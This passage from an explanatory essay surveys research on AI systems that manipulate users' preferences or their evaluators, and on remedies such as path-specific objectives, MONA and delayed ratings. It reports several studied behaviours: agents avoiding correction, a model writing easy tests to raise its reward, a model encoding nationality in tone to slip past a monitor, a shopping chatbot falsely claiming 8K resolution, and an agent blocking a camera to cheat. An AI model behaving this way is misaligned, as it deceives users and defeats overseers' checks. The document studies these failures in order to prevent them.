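This is because the system loses points once, while making the change, but gains from it at every later step. If it loses C points and then earns ε extra points per step, it makes up the loss after C/ε steps. Alice's assistant gives up 14 points during the two weeks of soothing and then gains 1 point a week, so it is ahead from week 17. If the later Alice rated fast food at 8.1 instead of 9, the assistant would be ahead from week 143. Any lasting gain, however small, eventually exceeds the loss. The theorem doesn't cover tastes that fade, as the podcast listeners' did, but Bob's case shows that a reversible change can also gain more points than it loses.

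The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a system with a short horizon ignores the later damage from its influence. Carroll and colleagues' example is clickbait, which gets a good response at first but leaves readers disillusioned with the site. Suppose a trusting reader rates honest headlines at 5 and clickbait at 8, but after one piece of clickbait she rates everything at 3. A myopic system starts with clickbait because 8 is more than 5. Over ten headlines, starting with clickbait gives a total of 35, while honest headlines give 50. A system with a ten-headline horizon therefore stays honest at least until the last headline, when there are no later ratings to lower. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

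A longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually lowers the score, as it does when disillusioned readers give lower ratings. The later Alice gives higher ratings, so no single horizon prevents both problems. Longer horizons are also attractive simply because many tasks take several steps. *UserRL* (2025), for example, describes training agents over multi-turn conversations, with an option to credit each turn with the discounted rewards of later turns.

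### Moving learners between environments

Even a horizon of one step doesn't guarantee a myopic system, because population-based training can select learners for benefits that arrive later. Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* to prevent this. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and after every step each learner moves to a different copy. If a learner accepts a loss now to improve its surroundings, another learner gets the benefit.

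In the two simple tests, context swapping brought the unwanted behavior close to the level seen with ordinary training. In the worst case, populations of ten learners with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Plain Q-learning with context swapping no longer failed in any run.

The method didn't work on the toy news site. When Krueger and colleagues combined it with population-based training, users' interests and the audience changed about as fast and as far as before. Without population-based training, it mainly hampered learning. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the site diverge, so the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for the next. This problem would presumably be worse with real groups of users, which differ from the start.

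### Changing what the system maximizes

Everitt and colleagues change the agent's objective and keep its horizon the same. In one version of their world of rocks and diamonds, the reward function mistakenly gives points for rocks at first. A tile represents the user, and whenever the agent crosses it, the user corrects the function to give points for diamonds. The researchers want an agent that accepts this correction and doesn't itself rewrite the function.

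One remedy is *current-reward-function optimization*. In the notation used for Alice, an ordinary system maximizes

R_θ₁(outcome 1) + R_θ₂(outcome 2) + R_θ₃(outcome 3) + …

where θ₂ and θ₃ may be results of what the system did. Under the remedy, it instead judges the whole future by the present standard:

R_θ₁(outcome 1) + R_θ₁(outcome 2) + R_θ₁(outcome 3) + …

If the standard changes, the system uses the new one from then on, but it gains nothing in advance by making the standard easier to satisfy.

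How the agent treats the user then depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that correction would make it stop collecting rocks, it detours around the user to avoid being corrected. For a person, this would be lock-in, because the assistant would protect Alice's present tastes from any change. If the agent is instead designed to plan as if it will keep collecting rocks whatever happens, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it crosses the tile, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

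A second remedy, *direct learning*, treats the intended reward function as a fixed fact unknown to the agent, and the user's feedback as evidence about it. No action can change the fact, so the agent gains only by getting better evidence. It could still go about this badly, for example by forcefully interrogating the user. The designers also have to specify in advance how feedback relates to the reward function, and unless they allow for feedback the agent has corrupted, the agent will misread it. In Alice's case, there may be no fixed fact about her preferences to learn.

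A third remedy uses the judgment that would have formed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that this would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. For Bob, the safe policy might be to show him no conspiracy content, and the system would serve the preferences he would have had under that policy. The system would then gain nothing by changing Bob's actual preferences, but it might also ignore a good change of mind that wouldn't have happened under the safe policy.

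### Why users are a harder case

Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that most of these remedies don't transfer to recommender systems. In the rocks and diamonds world, the changeable part is the reward function. In a feed, the user changes but the reward is a fixed count of clicks, so having the system use today's reward function makes no difference.

Everitt and colleagues' guarantees depend on keeping the standard separate from the rest of the world. One assumption is that the reward function gives no information about what will happen next. Evans and Kasirzadeh point out that a user's interests break this assumption, because those interests affect what the user clicks next, and the system has to record those clicks. They conclude that direct learning, the safe-policy method and the version of current-reward optimization that plans for correction do not transfer to this case.

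Evans and Kasirzadeh think one version of a recommender might have no incentive to change its users. Engineers would build a model of the user's preferences and reward the system for the clicks that this model predicts, whatever the user actually clicks, so changing the user would bring no reward. But a user might become interested in politics on their own, and a recommender that relied on an outdated model would continue to show them very little of it. If the engineers updated the model from recent clicks, it would also include any changes that the recommender had caused. Evans and Kasirzadeh regard telling the two kinds of change apart as an unsolved problem.

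The fixed model also has to cover everything that counts toward the score. If the company adds a reward for renewed subscriptions, and people with altered tastes renew more often, altering tastes can again raise the system's score.

This argument rules out the remedies as Everitt and colleagues first stated them, but it doesn't rule out using an imagined, uninfluenced standard. That standard has to replace the user's actual preferences wherever they affect the score, including through clicks.

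### Scoring an action as if the person had not changed

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, because there may be no acceptable way to rank them and a company that tried to steer them could do damage.

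A *path-specific objective* counts only some of the routes by which an action affects the reward. For each possible action, the designers estimate the reward on the assumption that the action has its usual effects on everything else, while the delicate part follows the course it would have taken after a default action:

score(a) = expected reward, given action a and θ as it would have been under the default

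Suppose the default for Alice is no soothing, so she keeps her original tastes. Good healthy meals then score 8 and fast food scores 1, whatever the assistant says to her. The calculation doesn't use the later Alice's 9. This objective gives no weight to induced preferences, while the penalized recommender described earlier still gave them some.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1 and the short path 10, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent can push the person into a river, which brings no reward but opens the short path.

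| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward if a push costs 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random move at each step | Usually takes the long path, but uses the short one if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path. Under that assumption, pushing achieves nothing and the short path stays blocked, so the agent takes the long path. Here the designers could simply have penalized pushing, as in the last column. The method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

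The agent in the last row sometimes pushes the person by accident and then deliberately takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility useful because the agent should be able to respond when the world changes. The flexibility is less reassuring when the delicate part is a person's tastes. If a recommender accidentally gives someone a taste for gossip and then treats their current tastes as the new starting point, it will serve that taste, and its next accident will alter tastes that have already shifted.

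### The test on the toy news site

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' news site. They ran 20 copies of the site for 2,000 steps, with a round of selection every ten steps, and repeated the experiment 100 times. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site because, in their view, a company may fairly win loyalty by giving good service.

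They changed the score that decided which recommenders survived each round, calculating it as if users' interests had followed a default course. They estimated that course in three ways, assuming that interests stayed as they were at the start, developed as they would have under random recommendations, or shifted slightly toward each user's favorite topic at every step.

All three versions reduced the drift in interests, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. None meaningfully reduced accuracy or affected how loyalty changed, and each added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping looked effective at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests drifted further.

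The path-specific versions reduced the drift but didn't stop it. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows them the same topics more often, so some of the drift comes from giving people what they like.

### When undirected influence does harm

The path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives use as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people encounter influences from many directions and can still think for themselves.

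The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because the algorithmic feed changed opinions on current issues, possibly as a side effect. It didn't detectably change party identification, so some beliefs may be stable while others aren't. One counterexample is enough to show that a system is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that a system is stable.

The method can fail badly in an unstable case such as clickbait. Suppose the designers treat the reader's trust as delicate and score every headline as if she still had it. Clickbait then scores 8 every time and an honest headline scores 5, so the system publishes clickbait ten times in a row, although the actual reader rates nine of those headlines at 3. The designers have removed the reward for keeping her trust along with the reward for changing her. Carroll and colleagues make the same criticism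 of the natural-shifts objective, which is their catalogue's entry for this method.

In another case, that of the reluctant poet, the assistant gains nothing from Derek coming to hate writing, but it still urges him to write, as it did under the natural-shifts objective. It has an incentive to change him under the broad definition, because every best policy changes him, but not under the narrow one.

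*Constructive Alignment* proposes caps on preference change, which would also limit such side effects. Researchers could describe someone's preferences as probabilities of choosing different things, and measure how far those probabilities are from the ones expected under the baseline. The paper's example is a feed that shortens people's attention spans by showing more and more short, fast videos. A cap would apply whether or not the feed benefited from this change.

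Both approaches require someone to estimate how people would have changed without the system. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the quantity their objective needs. Researchers can randomly assign people to see different posts for a month, but seeing the posts also changes people's tastes. No experiment can show how someone would respond to the month's last post if they had seen the earlier ones but kept the tastes of a person who hadn't. Researchers have to simulate that response or make further assumptions.

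The estimate of the default course also must not depend on anything the system's present action can affect, or the incentive returns. A company would break this rule if it based the estimate on its current users' latest behavior.

### Approval before the outcome

Work on language models has returned to short horizons, with a way to recover some of the lost foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combined myopic training with approval from an overseer who looks further ahead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action earns

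immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects

and training maximizes that sum for the current action alone. A plan can still unfold over many steps, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer when the system takes it. The system gains nothing now by arranging higher ratings later.

The researchers tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two-step tasks. In the task most like changing an evaluator, the model first wrote tests for a piece of software, then wrote the software and earned reward when it passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward rose, but its software did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its software did better on the held-back tests. Those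 tests could expose the problem because whether software works doesn't depend on the evaluator.

In the other task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Ordinary training, but not MONA, led the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more critically than an identical Welsh applicant's. The monitor that penalized mentions of nationality seems to have mattered little, since the results were similar when the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions.

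The protection failed when approval depended on outcomes. In a further test, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and approval for the summary depended on how that decision turned out. The model again learned to hide nationality in its tone. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise overseers to judge whether an action seems useful without observing its results. By this standard, a thumbs-up at the end of a long conversation is a poor signal, because it depends on the outcome and comes from someone the conversation has already influenced.

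Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA also leaves the system an incentive to influence the overseer's current approval, though not later ones, and they say the method can't solve sycophancy within a single reply. In the chatbot training by Williams and colleagues, the therapy conversations lasted only one turn, so MONA wouldn't have removed the reward for encouraging a harmful urge if the user gave the approval. An outside overseer might refuse to approve such replies, but would still have to decide whether to predict the satisfaction of the present Alice or the later one.

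The method makes a system less capable, because the system can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, both for this reason and because they thought the risks from those systems were limited. Removing the reward for influencing people also might not remove the habit if the model picked it up elsewhere.

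*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when the overseer is imperfect. An agent in a small grid should push one box into a hole, but it can get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the MONA team's published results, ordinary training produced this cheating 91.5% of the time. With perfect approval, the agent never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behavior. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time.

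That isn't strong evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely finishes the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer training might improve the result or bring the cheating back.

### Approval after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recommends nearly the opposite. It argues that people misjudge advice when they rate it immediately, because the chatbot has influenced what they expect to happen. In its main example, a chatbot advises shoppers who can't see the products' full details. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of people's purchases fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. One model learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

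One remedy is to simulate what happens after a shopper's purchase and only then ask for a rating of the chatbot. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so false promises no longer raise its rating. Researchers trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on ratings from a larger model that played the shopper. With the later ratings, satisfaction and real value rose together. In a study with real people, participants made better choices and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained on later ratings.

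This is the longer horizon that helped with clickbait, applied to chatbots. It works because the television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Liang and colleagues assume that the shopper's preferences stay fixed and only her expectations can be wrong. If the chatbot had persuaded her to stop caring about resolution, she would still be satisfied after seeing the outcome. A later rating would also reward the chatbot if the later Alice were content with her burgers.

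Farquhar and colleagues discuss this method in the MONA paper and consider early approval safer for future systems, with other methods used against flattery. Later ratings help against a system that misleads people about what they will get, while early approval helps against one that takes several steps to prepare its evaluator to approve. A company that adopts only one of these methods will remain more exposed to the failure that the other addresses.

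These two methods have come closest to practical use, but neither team tested whether training changed what real people wanted. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested path-specific objectives only in simulations, where they could define the users' preferences themselves.

Even if training gave a system no incentive to change its users, a company's live tests could still favor a version that happens to make them easier to please. In the news-site experiment, the path-specific objective worked by changing the score used for selection, so a company would have to change the score in its launch tests too. It could ask people who haven't used either version to rate what each recommends. Neither version would have changed these raters, though their tastes might differ from those of the company's users.
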